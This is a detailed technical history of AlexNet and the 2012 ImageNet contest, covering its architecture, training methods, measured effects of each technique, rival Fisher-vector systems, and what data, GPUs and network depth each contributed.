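The ImageNet error rates are top-5, while the others count only the first guess. The digit and traffic-sign tasks had far fewer categories than the ImageNet contest, but the Chinese character task had nearly four times as many, with about three-quarters as many training images. On both digits and signs, the best other system was also a convolutional network. The Chinese character result is therefore the closest parallel to AlexNet, because a convolutional network replaced hand-designed features and removed about a third of the errors, at least seven months before the ImageNet result.

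The objection about images is stronger, because AlexNet took in 65 times as many numbers per image as the Chinese character network, and its images were photographs of objects in varied surroundings. The handwritten characters came from 3,755 classes, but each was a centred pattern of strokes on a plain background. IDSIA also set a record on CIFAR-10's photographs, but those are only 32 by 32 pixels and have ten categories. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) itself describes the 2011 successes as rivalling humans in "important limited visual domains".

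IDSIA did not enter any of the first three ImageNet contests, so its results do not change the size of the 2012 jump, which is measured against the contest's earlier winners. They matter more for judging how surprising the jump was. A researcher who had followed the handwriting and traffic sign contests had good reason to think that a large convolutional network might do well on photographs, given enough labeled images, though there was no direct evidence that it would.

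### Google's network of June 2012

*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, presented in June 2012 by Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford, described a nine-layer network with about a billion weights. Each unit looked at a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but the weights were not shared between positions. The team trained it on 10 million still images from YouTube videos, each 200 by 200 pixels, which took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Although the images had no labels, one unit came to respond strongly to cat faces.

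The team then added a classifier and trained the whole network on labelled photographs from the full ImageNet collection. Classifying these was much harder than the contest task, which had 1,000 categories.

| ImageNet collection | Best earlier method | Google, labelled images only | Google, with unsupervised pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

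On 22,000 categories, Le and colleagues reported a 70% relative improvement, with the share of images for which the first guess was right rising from 9.3% to 15.8%. The error rate fell from 90.7% to 84.2%, a relative reduction of only 7%. On 10,000 categories, the Fisher vector system of Sánchez and Perronnin held the earlier record, and Google's network beat it only with pretraining.

A neural network had already set records on ImageNet photographs three months before the contest deadline, but this took a thousand machines and the gain over Fisher vectors was modest. Someone judging by this result alone might have expected neural networks to improve slowly and at great expense. IDSIA had used only a handful of graphics cards, but on much simpler images.

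### What vision researchers thought of neural networks

Many computer vision researchers still doubted that networks trained from raw pixels could compete on photographs. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. According to the prologue, most researchers in the field believed that people had to design such systems by hand, with a detailed understanding of the task.

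This is the winners' account, and one rejected paper does not show what a whole field expected. The same conference, CVPR, accepted IDSIA's paper on its contest-winning networks in 2012. But Hinton had met such doubts himself. In 2011 he asked colleagues what would convince them that neural networks were the future. Jitendra Malik, a sceptical vision researcher, suggested PASCAL VOC. Hinton said its dataset was too small, and Malik suggested ImageNet instead.

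## How AlexNet worked and what it scored in 2012

Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, graduate students in Hinton's group at Toronto, took on the contest Malik had suggested. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to train a convolutional network on ImageNet. Krizhevsky had already written a GPU program for such networks and run it on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. He extended it to use several GPUs at once, installed it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent the next year changing the network's settings and retraining it.

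Most of the experiments used the 2010 contest data, for which the test answers were public.

### From pixels to 1,000 probabilities

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper, describes the network layer by layer. The program first shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long and cuts out the central square. The only other preparation is to subtract from each pixel the average value at that position over the training set. The network takes in a 224 by 224 pixel piece of the square, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total.

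The first layer slides 96 filters over this input. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in all three colours and moves four pixels at a time, producing a 55 by 55 map. (An input 224 pixels wide would actually give (224 − 11)/4 + 1 = 54.25, so people who rebuild the network usually use 227 pixels, which gives exactly 55.) Max-pooling shrinks the maps to 27 by 27 after the first layer, 13 by 13 after the second, and 6 by 6 after the fifth. The last three layers are fully connected, meaning they have no shared filters. The table lists the number of weights, calculated from the sizes of the filters and layers.

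| Layer | Filters or units | Numbers it produces | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 | 290,400 | 35,000 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 | 186,624 | 307,000 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 64,896 | 885,000 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 | 64,896 | 664,000 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 | 43,264 | 442,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
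| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

AlexNet has about 61 million weights and 659,000 units, which Krizhevsky and his co-authors round to 60 million and 650,000. The three fully connected layers hold 96% of the weights, and the first alone holds more than half, because each of its 4,096 units is connected to all 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 outputs of the last pooling step.

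Most of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected layers, but most of its computation is in the convolutional layers, because a filter reuses its weights at every position. The team's workshop slides, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), give a total of 630 million connections. Only about 59 million of those belong to the fully connected layers, so convolution accounts for about nine-tenths of the arithmetic.

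The last layer's 1,000 outputs pass through a formula called the softmax, which turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the output for category i,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three categories and outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average log probability that the network gives to the correct label across the training photographs.

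After training, the first layer's 96 filters responded to edges and stripes of various widths and directions and to patches of colour. The network learned to detect direction from labelled images, whereas researchers had built a similar sensitivity into SIFT by formula.

### Units that train quickly

Krizhevsky and colleagues rank four unusual features of the network by estimated importance, starting with the function each unit applies to its sum. Units usually applied a smooth curve that levels off, such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. AlexNet's units, called rectified linear units (ReLUs), instead apply f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

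This difference affects how training adjusts the weights. A tanh unit outputs 0.995 for a sum of 3 and 0.999 for a sum of 4, so at sums this large, changing its weights barely affects the error and training barely moves them. A ReLU's slope stays at 1 however large its sum becomes.

To measure the effect, the team trained two versions of a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, choosing the best step size for each. The ReLU version reached 25% training error six times as fast as the tanh version. The paper doesn't report how much ReLUs changed AlexNet's error. The speedup varies with network design, but if it had also been sixfold for AlexNet, each training run with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five or six days, and Krizhevsky could not have spent a year trying out variations. He and his co-authors write that they could not have experimented with networks this large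 using the older units. They credit Nair and Hinton's 2010 work for the ReLU.

### Two graphics cards

The cards were NVIDIA GTX 580s with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so the team put half of the filters on each. Filters in the third layer and units in the fully connected layers take input from both cards. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers take input only from their own card, which reduces communication and halves the number of weights in those layers. IDSIA's similar layout kept the parts separate until the end.

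The split network had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower, and a top-1 error 1.7 points lower, than a network on one card with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers. This comparison measures the benefit of the extra filters that the second card made room for. It probably understates that benefit, because the single-card network kept its last convolutional layer and its fully connected layers at full size, which made it more than half as big as AlexNet. The larger network also trained slightly faster, since two cards shared the work.

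As a side effect of splitting the network across two graphics cards, the first-layer filters on one card became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other responded mainly to colour. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights.

### Normalisation and overlapping pooling

Another device, local response normalisation, makes filters compete. At each position in the image, the program divides a filter's output by a quantity that grows with the outputs of the neighbouring filters at the same position. If aᵢ is the output of filter i after the ReLU,

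bᵢ = aᵢ ÷ (2 + 0.0001 × Σⱼ aⱼ²)^0.75

where the sum runs over five filters, namely filter i itself and two on either side in an arbitrary fixed order. Suppose a filter's output is 10. If its four neighbours are silent, the result is 5.9. If each neighbour's output is 100, the result is 2.6. A strong response therefore damps weaker ones beside it, an idea that the team took from the behaviour of real nerve cells. Normalisation after the first and second layers lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points and the top-1 error by 1.4. On CIFAR-10, a four-layer network had 13% error without it and 11% with it.

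Pooling layers usually divide a feature map into separate blocks. AlexNet's pooling layers take the largest value in each 3-by-3 block and move two steps at a time, so neighbouring blocks overlap by one row or column. This lowered the top-5 error by 0.3 percentage points compared with separate 2-by-2 blocks, which produce maps of the same size.

### Keeping 60 million weights from memorising

Each training label picks one of 1,000 classes, which conveys about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The 1.28 million labels therefore carry about 13 million bits, or a fifth of a bit for each of the network's weights. That is too little to prevent overfitting, so Krizhevsky and his co-authors used two main methods to reduce it.

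The team enlarged the training set with altered copies of the photographs. Each time a photograph came up, the program cut a random 224 by 224 pixel piece out of the 256 by 256 square and sometimes flipped it left to right. With 32 shifts in each direction and two orientations, this gives 2,048 versions of every photograph, though these closely resemble one another. The team reports no error rate for training without the crops, but says the network overfitted so badly without them that they would have had to make it much smaller.

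They also changed the colours of the training photographs. The program found the main directions in which red, green and blue values vary together across the training set, then shifted all the pixels of a photograph by a small random amount along those directions. The altered copies taught the network to ignore changes in the brightness and colour of the light, which don't change what an object is. Recolouring lowered the top-1 error by more than one percentage point. The CPU prepared all the altered copies while the GPUs worked on the previous batch, so they added no training time.

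To classify a new photograph, the network processes ten crops of it (the four corners, the centre, and the mirror images of all five) and averages the ten sets of probabilities. On the 2010 test photographs, this averaging gave a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 18.3% for a single crop.

The other remedy was dropout, which Hinton's group had only just introduced. At each training step, the program switches off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half. Because a unit can't depend on any particular other unit being active, it has to learn something useful in many different combinations. With 8,192 units to switch on or off, the program trains a different thinned-out network at practically every step, and all of these networks share the same weights. To classify a new photograph, the program keeps every unit on and halves each output, so that the sums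 passed to the next layer match their average size in training. This approximates averaging the predictions of all the thinned-out networks.

AlexNet used dropout in its first two fully connected layers, which hold about 54.5 million of the network's 61 million weights. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps the network needed to converge. Without it, the network overfit substantially, though there is no published error rate for that case.

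### Five or six days of training

The program worked through the photographs in batches of 128 and adjusted every weight after each batch. If w is a weight, g the average slope of the error with respect to that weight over the batch, ε the learning rate and v a running step, the rule is

v ← 0.9 v − 0.0005 ε w − ε g

w ← w + v

The first term, momentum, carries over nine-tenths of the previous step. If the slope stays the same for many batches, the steps grow to about ten times the size a single batch would produce. The second term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Weight decay normally reduces overfitting, but the team found that it also helped the network fit its training photographs.

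The learning rate started at 0.01, and Krizhevsky divided it by ten whenever the error on the validation images stopped falling, which happened three times. Training ran for 90 passes through the training set, each of about 10,000 batches, and updated every weight about 900,000 times. It took five to six days, at a rate of 220 to 270 images a second.

According to slides by Krizhevsky and colleagues, AlexNet's training photographs took up 27 gigabytes as ordinary JPEG files, compared with the 1.4 terabytes that Sánchez and his colleagues had needed for uncompressed Fisher vectors of a single type. While the GPUs trained on one batch, the computer copied the next to GPU memory, altered the one after that and loaded a fourth from disk.

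### What each device was worth

The table collects the effects that Krizhevsky and his co-authors measured, in percentage points of error.

| Device | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| More filters, spread over two GPUs | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Local response normalisation | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Recoloured training photographs | more than −1 | no figure |
| Averaging over ten pieces of each test photograph | −1.5 | −1.3 |
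| Removing one of the middle convolutional layers | about +2 | no figure |
| ReLU, random crops, dropout | no figure | no figure |

The team took the loss of accuracy from removing a convolutional layer as evidence that depth matters, since each of these layers holds only a small share of the weights. They put that share at no more than 1%, though it is closer to 1.5% for the third layer. The inference is reasonable, but a shallower network might have recovered some of the lost accuracy with more filters or different settings, and the paper does not describe an attempt to retune it.

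The four techniques with a top-5 figure add up to 4.0 points, less than half of AlexNet's lead over its nearest rival. This sum is only a rough guide, because the effects may not be additive. The three techniques without a figure made it possible to train a network of this size.

### One network, five networks and seven

AlexNet's contest entry was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The networks had similar designs but made partly different mistakes, so averaging cancelled some of them out. Since the softmax gives probabilities, the team could average them directly, while the scores of several SVMs usually need rescaling first. The table gives the error on the 2012 photographs.

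| System | Training images | Top-1, validation | Top-5, validation | Top-5, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | contest only | 40.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Five networks | contest only | 38.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| One network with a sixth convolutional layer | all of ImageNet, then contest | 39.0% | 16.6% | – |
| Seven networks | five contest only, two with all of ImageNet | 36.7% | 15.4% | 15.3% |

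The network described above is the one in the first row, with an error of 18.2%. Averaging five such networks lowered the error by 1.8 points. The single networks have only a validation score, but for the two entries with both scores, validation and test differ by at most 0.1 points. The team had used the validation images to decide when to lower the learning rate, and the close match suggests that this did not make the validation errors misleadingly low.

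For the last two rows, the team first trained a network on the whole ImageNet release of autumn 2011, with 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories, a step called pretraining. They then continued training on the contest's 1.28 million images. The pretrained networks also had an extra layer, so the improvement from 18.2% to 16.6% does not come from the additional images alone.

AlexNet's error rate is usually quoted as 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Both figures are in the paper's abstract, which attributes the 15.3% to "a variant of this model". That variant was an ensemble of seven networks, two of which had been trained on about twelve times as many images as the contest supplied. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, used only the contest's images. With the same data, AlexNet scored 16.4%, which reduces its lead from 10.9 points to 9.8 and the share of errors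 eliminated from 42% to 37%. That 16.4% result, from AlexNet's own team, SuperVision, was the second-best entry in the official list.

The correction is small compared with the lead. A single network, with no ensemble and no extra images, was 8 points ahead of Tokyo's entry, which combined several classifiers. Adding back the 4.0 points for the techniques in the earlier table would raise the network's error to about 22%, still about 4 points below Tokyo's.

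Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) report an error rate of 18.9% on the 2010 photographs and 500,000 units in the conference proceedings abstract, but 17.0% and 650,000 units in the full paper. The abstract probably describes an earlier version of the network, which fits the museum's account of constant retraining.

### The 2012 ranking

*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, workshop slides by Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012), reports 107 registrations and 30 submissions across three tasks. Six teams entered the classification task. The table, taken from ImageNet's list of results, shows each team's best entry on the supplied data.

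| Team | Top-5 error | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto) | 16.4% | five convolutional networks |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% | Fisher vectors from four kinds of descriptor |
| Oxford | 27.0% | Fisher vectors from SIFT and colour, plus an object detector |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.1% | Fisher vectors from SIFT and colour, about a million numbers per image |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% | the 2011 winner's encoding with more colour descriptors |
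| LEAR-XRCE | 34.5% | Fisher vectors, nearest category average |

The other five teams all built on Fisher vectors or on the 2011 winner's version of them, and the best three finished within one percentage point of each other. ISI tried four ways of combining its classifiers, with errors between 26.2% and 27.0%. LEAR-XRCE was testing a method that can add new categories without retraining, so its lower place is weak evidence of the limits of hand-designed features.

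The best entry with hand-designed features was therefore slightly worse than Xerox's 25.8% in 2011. Individual laboratories did improve. ISI cut its error by 9.8 points, from 36.0% to 26.2%, but this only brought it close to Xerox's result from the year before, and it was still 9.8 points behind SuperVision. The new dog breeds may have made the 2012 photographs a little harder, which would hide some progress, but is unlikely to hide ten points.

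SuperVision did not enter the third task, which was to tell 120 dog breeds apart given the dog's position in the image. ISI won that task with Fisher vectors.

### Where the lead came from

The organisers scored only top-5 error in 2012, so the lead might have depended on that measure. In the supplement to *Detecting avocados to zucchinis* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2013), they compared SuperVision with Oxford while allowing from one to five guesses. SuperVision's lead in accuracy stayed between 10.8 and 11.7 percentage points.

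The share of Oxford's errors that SuperVision avoided depends on the measure. It was 39% for top-5 error, which allows five guesses per image. On the first guess, SuperVision's error was about 38%, which puts Oxford's at 49% or 50%, so the 11-point gap was less than a quarter of Oxford's errors. Claims that the 2012 result nearly halved the error refer to top-5 error.

In ImageNet's category-by-category analysis, SuperVision did better than ISI on nearly all of the 1,000 categories. Its largest margins were 52 points for weasels, 39 for Great Danes, and 36 for both reels and spatulas. ISI's largest were 6 points, for fountains, jigsaw puzzles and chain-link fences. Each category has 100 test photographs, so a 6-point margin is six photographs, and chance alone could produce a few differences of that size among 1,000 categories.

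Mostly the same categories were difficult for both systems. Ladles were the hardest for SuperVision, with 31% accuracy, compared with 11% for ISI. On hatchets, SuperVision scored 36% and ISI 13%. Tools like these have little surface pattern and often share the picture with other objects. Both systems recognised all 100 geysers.

Many of SuperVision's mistakes were confusions between closely related categories. When Russakovsky and colleagues counted any breed of dog as correct for a picture of a dog, its accuracy on dogs was above 99%. Its accuracy on birds, scored the same way, was 98%.

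### Drawing a box around the object

The second task required a program to name the object and draw a box around it. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. For example, if both boxes are 10 by 10 and the guess is 2 units too far to the right, they share 80 units of area and cover 120, a ratio of 0.67, so the guess passes. If the guess is 4 units too far to the right, they share 60 and cover 140, a ratio of 0.43, so it fails.

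SuperVision also won the localization task, with an error of 34.2% on the supplied data, ahead of Oxford at 50.0% and ISI at 53.6%. Its lead of 15.8 points was larger than its lead in classification, which is surprising because Oxford used a detector built for finding objects, while SuperVision had designed its network for naming them. SuperVision led partly because it named more photographs correctly, and a program cannot score on a photograph it has misnamed. But it also placed the box correctly on 78% of the photographs it had named correctly, compared with 68% for Oxford.

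SuperVision's lead was much less even in localization. It beat Oxford on 825 of the 1,000 categories, and the other 175 tended to be those whose objects are small or could be anywhere in the picture. SuperVision got 1% of volleyballs right, 65 percentage points behind Oxford. Russakovsky and colleagues ranked the categories by how often a box copied from another photograph of the same kind of object would count as correct. The two systems tied at 40.4% accuracy on the 225 hardest categories by this ranking, and Oxford did better on even smaller objects.

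SuperVision's lead over Oxford came mostly from natural objects. It correctly named and located 76.8% of animals, plants and other natural objects, compared with Oxford's 51.4%. For man-made objects, the figures were 57.0% and 48.6%. Surface texture also affected SuperVision's results more than Oxford's. SuperVision located 82% of the highly textured objects it had named correctly, such as honeycombs, but only 65% of those without texture, such as punching bags. Oxford's rate was between 65% and 68% at every level of texture.

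## What GPUs, data and the convolutional network each contributed

In the 2012 contest, SuperVision and its rivals trained on the same photographs, but SuperVision used a different method on different hardware. The ranking alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the convolutional network from that of the GPUs, or show how much either would have helped with fewer photographs. Later experiments came closer to changing one thing at a time.

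### A different method on the same photographs

Oxford's group, which came third in 2012 with Fisher vectors, entered two kinds of system in 2013. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists the scores for each and for their combination. All were trained only on the contest's images. The 2012 row shows the group's score with plain Fisher vectors.

| Oxford entry | Year | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors and SVMs | 2012 | 27.3% |
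| Two-layer network of Fisher vectors | 2013 | 23.1% |
| One convolutional network | 2013 | 17.7% |
| Fisher network and convolutional network combined | 2013 | 15.2% |

The same researchers, with the same training images, did 5.4 points better with a convolutional network. Their network was much like AlexNet but had fewer filters, and they trained it on one more kind of altered photograph, which imitated partly hidden objects. Multiplying its probabilities for each category by those of the Fisher vector system took 2.5 points off the convolutional network's error, more than the 1.8 points that SuperVision had gained by averaging five networks instead of using one. Fisher vectors evidently still captured information that the convolutional network missed.

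Other teams also entered systems without neural networks, and two came close to the score of Oxford's Fisher network. The National University of Singapore scored 22.4% with an extended version of the method that had won PASCAL VOC in 2012. MIL, a University of Tokyo team that shared several members with the 2012 runner-up, scored 24.4% with Fisher vectors and linear classifiers. The lowest error from a hand-designed entry fell 3.8 points in a year, from 26.2% to 22.4%, but was still 6 points above AlexNet's 2012 score.

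Convolutional networks did not always score well. Several of the 2013 networks did worse than Singapore's hand-designed system, and one of these, trained for two days on a single GPU, had an error rate of 26.2%.

### Fisher vectors with an extra layer

AlexNet had more layers than the Fisher-vector systems and, unlike them, learned every layer from labelled photographs. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman studied the effect of depth by adding one layer to a Fisher-vector system. Oxford entered this two-layer network in 2013.

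An ordinary Fisher vector summarises all the patches of a photograph, or of a large region of it. The Oxford team instead computed one for each of many small overlapping windows, five to eleven patch positions wide. Each vector had 2 × 80 × 512 = 81,920 numbers, far too many to store for thousands of windows per photograph. So the team trained 1,000 linear classifiers, one per category, and kept only their 1,000 scores for each window. It joined the scores of four neighbouring windows, reduced these 4,000 numbers to 256 with principal component analysis, and treated each list of 256 as a new descriptor. A second Fisher vector then summarised the new descriptors over the whole photograph. The team trained the final classifiers on the whole-photograph vectors from both layers.

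Each new descriptor covers a wider area than a SIFT patch, so it can in principle register combinations of patches, such as an eye above a nose. The photographs' labels influence the compression step, but the team trained the layers one after another. AlexNet's training instead used classification errors to adjust all the layers together.

The table gives the results on the 2010 test photographs, converted to error.

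| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Sánchez and Perronnin, 2011 | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| Oxford, first Fisher layer only | 44.6% | 23.6% |
| Oxford, second Fisher layer only | 43.8% | 22.3% |
| Oxford, both layers | 40.5% | 20.8% |
| AlexNet, without averaging over pieces of the photograph | 39.0% | 18.3% |
| AlexNet, with averaging | 37.5% | 17.0% |
| Oxford's rebuilt AlexNet combined with its Fisher network | 33.2% | 14.4% |

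The one-layer system was 5.3 points behind AlexNet without averaging, and adding the second layer cut that gap by 2.8 points. Vector length is unlikely to be the reason. With SIFT alone, Oxford's one-layer system had an error of 31.6% using vectors of 82,000 numbers, while Sánchez and Perronnin's system had an error of 32.1% using 524,000.

Simonyan and colleagues concluded that a single extra layer brings a large gain and that depth may help well beyond neural networks. Only 1.3 points of the gain came from replacing the first layer's output with the second's. The other 1.5 came from using both together, which resembles the old practice of averaging different descriptions of a photograph. The remaining gap to AlexNet does not cleanly measure the effect of learning all the layers jointly, because AlexNet also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and the Fisher network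 did not.

Removing layers from AlexNet gives stronger evidence about depth. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) rebuilt the network and came within 0.1 percentage points of the original's error. They then removed layers and trained each smaller version from scratch.

| Version | Layers | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 8 | 18.1% |
| Without the third and fourth convolutional layers | 6 | 22.1% |
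| Without the first two fully connected layers | 6 | 22.4% |
| Without all four | 4 | 50.1% |

The two six-layer versions would still have beaten every rival in 2012, but the four-layer version would have come last by a wide margin. It got 71% of its own training photographs wrong on the first guess, so it was failing to learn the task rather than memorising the photographs. Zeiler and Fergus did not report tuning a four-layer network separately, and a better one surely exists. Still, a convolutional network trained on a GPU with the contest's full data could do much worse than Fisher vectors if it was too shallow.

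### The same network with fewer photographs

Zeiler and Fergus also tested their network, an improved version of AlexNet, on two much smaller collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, with about 101 and 256 object categories. In one version, they trained the whole network on the small collection, starting from random weights. In the other, they kept the first seven layers as trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on the small collection. Before the ImageNet training, they removed the few hundred photographs that also appear in the Caltech collections from the ImageNet training set.

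The table gives the share of test photographs that the first guess labelled correctly, averaged over categories.

| Training photographs | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 15 per category | 22.8% | 83.8% | 73.2% |
| Caltech-101, 30 per category | 46.5% | 86.5% | 84.3% |
| Caltech-256, 45 per category | 31.2% | 72.7% | 51.9% |

When trained from scratch on 30 photographs per category, the network made more than three times as many mistakes as the best earlier method. On ImageNet, it made fewer mistakes than the best earlier method. A researcher who tried such a network on a typical image collection of the 2000s would have concluded that it was much worse than the usual methods, which was true for that collection.

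The comparison somewhat exaggerates the need for data. Even with 30 photographs per category, Caltech-101 supplied only about 3,000 for training, or some 20,000 weights per photograph in a network the size of AlexNet. A much smaller network trained from scratch would probably have done better, and Zeiler and Fergus chose their design based on its results on ImageNet. The test also covers only the two ends of the range, roughly 1,500 to 12,000 photographs and 1.3 million, so it doesn't show whether AlexNet would have won the contest with, for instance, 200,000.

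When Zeiler and Fergus enlarged both the middle convolutional layers and the fully connected layers of the network, top-1 error on the training photographs fell to 10.0%, compared with 33.1% for their standard network. Error on new photographs was 38.3%, almost the same as the standard network's 38.4%, because the extra weights had memorised the training photographs. Training on more photographs might have made those weights more useful, although SuperVision's pretraining on about twelve times as many images had lowered the error of a single network by only 1.6 points, and part of that came from an additional layer.

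Fisher vectors gained from data too, but less. In Sánchez and Perronnin's Flickr experiment, the longest vectors gained about 10.5 points of mean average precision when the training set grew 25-fold, from 1,800 to 45,000 photographs. A further 20-fold increase, to 926,000, added about half as much. The labels came from the names of Flickr groups, so some were wrong, and cleaner labels might have helped more. Even so, a hand-designed system was already useful with a few thousand photographs and improved slowly after that.

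### How much computation AlexNet used

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis by the AI company of the computing behind well-known systems, estimates AlexNet's training run in two ways. One counts the arithmetic:

1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

The factor of 2 counts each multiplication and each addition separately. The factor of 3 includes computing the corrections to the weights, which takes about twice as many operations as computing the guesses. OpenAI rounds its inputs and reports a total of 470 petaFLOP, or 470 × 10¹⁵ operations.

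The other method starts from the hardware. A GTX 580 can do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second, and OpenAI assumes that a program achieves a third of that:

2 GPUs × 1.58 trillion per second × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 500 petaFLOP

OpenAI aims for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and the two results differ by less than that. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) lists AlexNet at 266 "teraflop/s-days", which appears to conflict with these results, but the column heading must be wrong. The inputs printed beside the figure multiply to about 89 petaFLOP, or 266 petaFLOP with the same factor of 3 for computing the corrections. The paper also counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation. Counting them separately doubles its figure to 532 petaFLOP.

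### The same run without GPUs

OpenAI assumes that a program on an ordinary processor reaches 17% of the maximum speed. A good four-core desktop processor from 2011, running at 3.4 billion cycles a second with up to 16 operations per core in each cycle, has a maximum of 218 billion operations a second. At 17% of that, or 37 billion operations a second, AlexNet's 470 petaFLOP of training would take about 147 days.

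IDSIA's largest networks ran about sixty times as fast on a GPU as on a conventional processor. At that ratio, AlexNet's roughly eleven GPU-days would equal about 660 processor-days, close to the 590 days that the estimate above implies for a single core. The two figures are consistent if IDSIA's comparison program ran on one core, which seems likely but is a guess.

A single five-month training run on a desktop processor would have been possible, but that pace would have ruled out the way Krizhevsky worked. In the year he spent changing settings and retraining, he had time for about 65 complete runs on the two GPUs, compared with two on the desktop processor. Much of AlexNet's design, such as the number of layers and filters, came from that trial and error.

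A cluster of ordinary computers was another alternative to GPUs. Oxford trained its Fisher network on SIFT descriptors in about a day on 200 processor cores, without GPUs. The same cluster could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in roughly three days if the work had divided perfectly, but the machines would have spent much of their time sending weights to one another. AlexNet had 60 million weights, which take up 240 megabytes, and training adjusted them about 900,000 times. Google got around such obstacles by using 1,000 machines for its network of June 2012. Training something like AlexNet without GPUs was therefore possible for a large company, but not for a graduate student with a computer in his bedroom.

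More computing power would not have done much for the older method either. When Sánchez and Perronnin trained their linear classifiers for ten times as many steps, accuracy rose by only one or two points. Longer vectors and denser patches helped more, but storing and reading the data was as much of a burden as the arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown believe that scaling up the earlier systems to AlexNet's accuracy would have taken far more computation than AlexNet did. They give no estimate for AlexNet, but suggest that for new capabilities in general the saving in computation might be a hundredfold or more. The hand-designed entries of 2013 are consistent with this view but do not test it, because no one used a hundred times as much computation on them.

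### Were the GPUs new?

NVIDIA released the GTX 580 in late 2010, almost two years before the contest deadline, and CUDA had been available since 2007. OpenAI describes the use of GPUs in machine learning as uncommon before 2012. Groups that had used them, including IDSIA, had already shown large gains in speed, so the main change in 2012 was that more researchers took notice.

A network like AlexNet could be trained on one GPU. Zeiler and Fergus trained their improved version on a single GTX 580 in 12 days, using code adapted from Krizhevsky's. One such network had a top-5 error of 16.5% on the validation images, compared with 18.2% for one AlexNet. OpenAI estimates that this training run took 532 petaFLOP, about as much as AlexNet's. AlexNet's second GPU shortened each run by about a week.

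A researcher trying to reproduce AlexNet's result in 2008 would have lacked the contest's training set, which did not yet exist, and would have had slower graphics cards with less memory. If chips had doubled in speed every two years, a 2008 card would have been about half as fast as the GTX 580, and training AlexNet on two of them would have taken eleven or twelve days. Memory would have been the harder limit, because AlexNet was already too large for one 3-gigabyte card and 2008 cards typically held a gigabyte or less. The researcher could have spread the network over more cards or made it smaller.

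### Whether all three were needed

Zeiler and Fergus gave three reasons for the revival of convolutional networks: training sets with millions of labelled examples, fast GPU programs, and better ways to prevent overfitting, such as dropout. The usual claim is that the 2012 result needed large data, GPUs and a deep convolutional network together, but the experiments support the need for some of these more strongly than others.

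There is strong evidence that data mattered. The network that won on ImageNet did very badly when trained on a few thousand photographs, with the same design and GPUs. The evidence for the convolutional network is nearly as strong, because hand-designed systems trained on the same ImageNet photographs could not get below 22.4% error a year later. The Fisher network and the four-layer AlexNet both suggest that depth accounts for part of this gap.

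GPUs contributed only speed, and they were necessary only because networks of that generation used computation wastefully. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 a network called EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, making four passes through the photographs instead of 90. On the four-core processor of 2011, at the same 17% of maximum speed, that training run would take three or four days.

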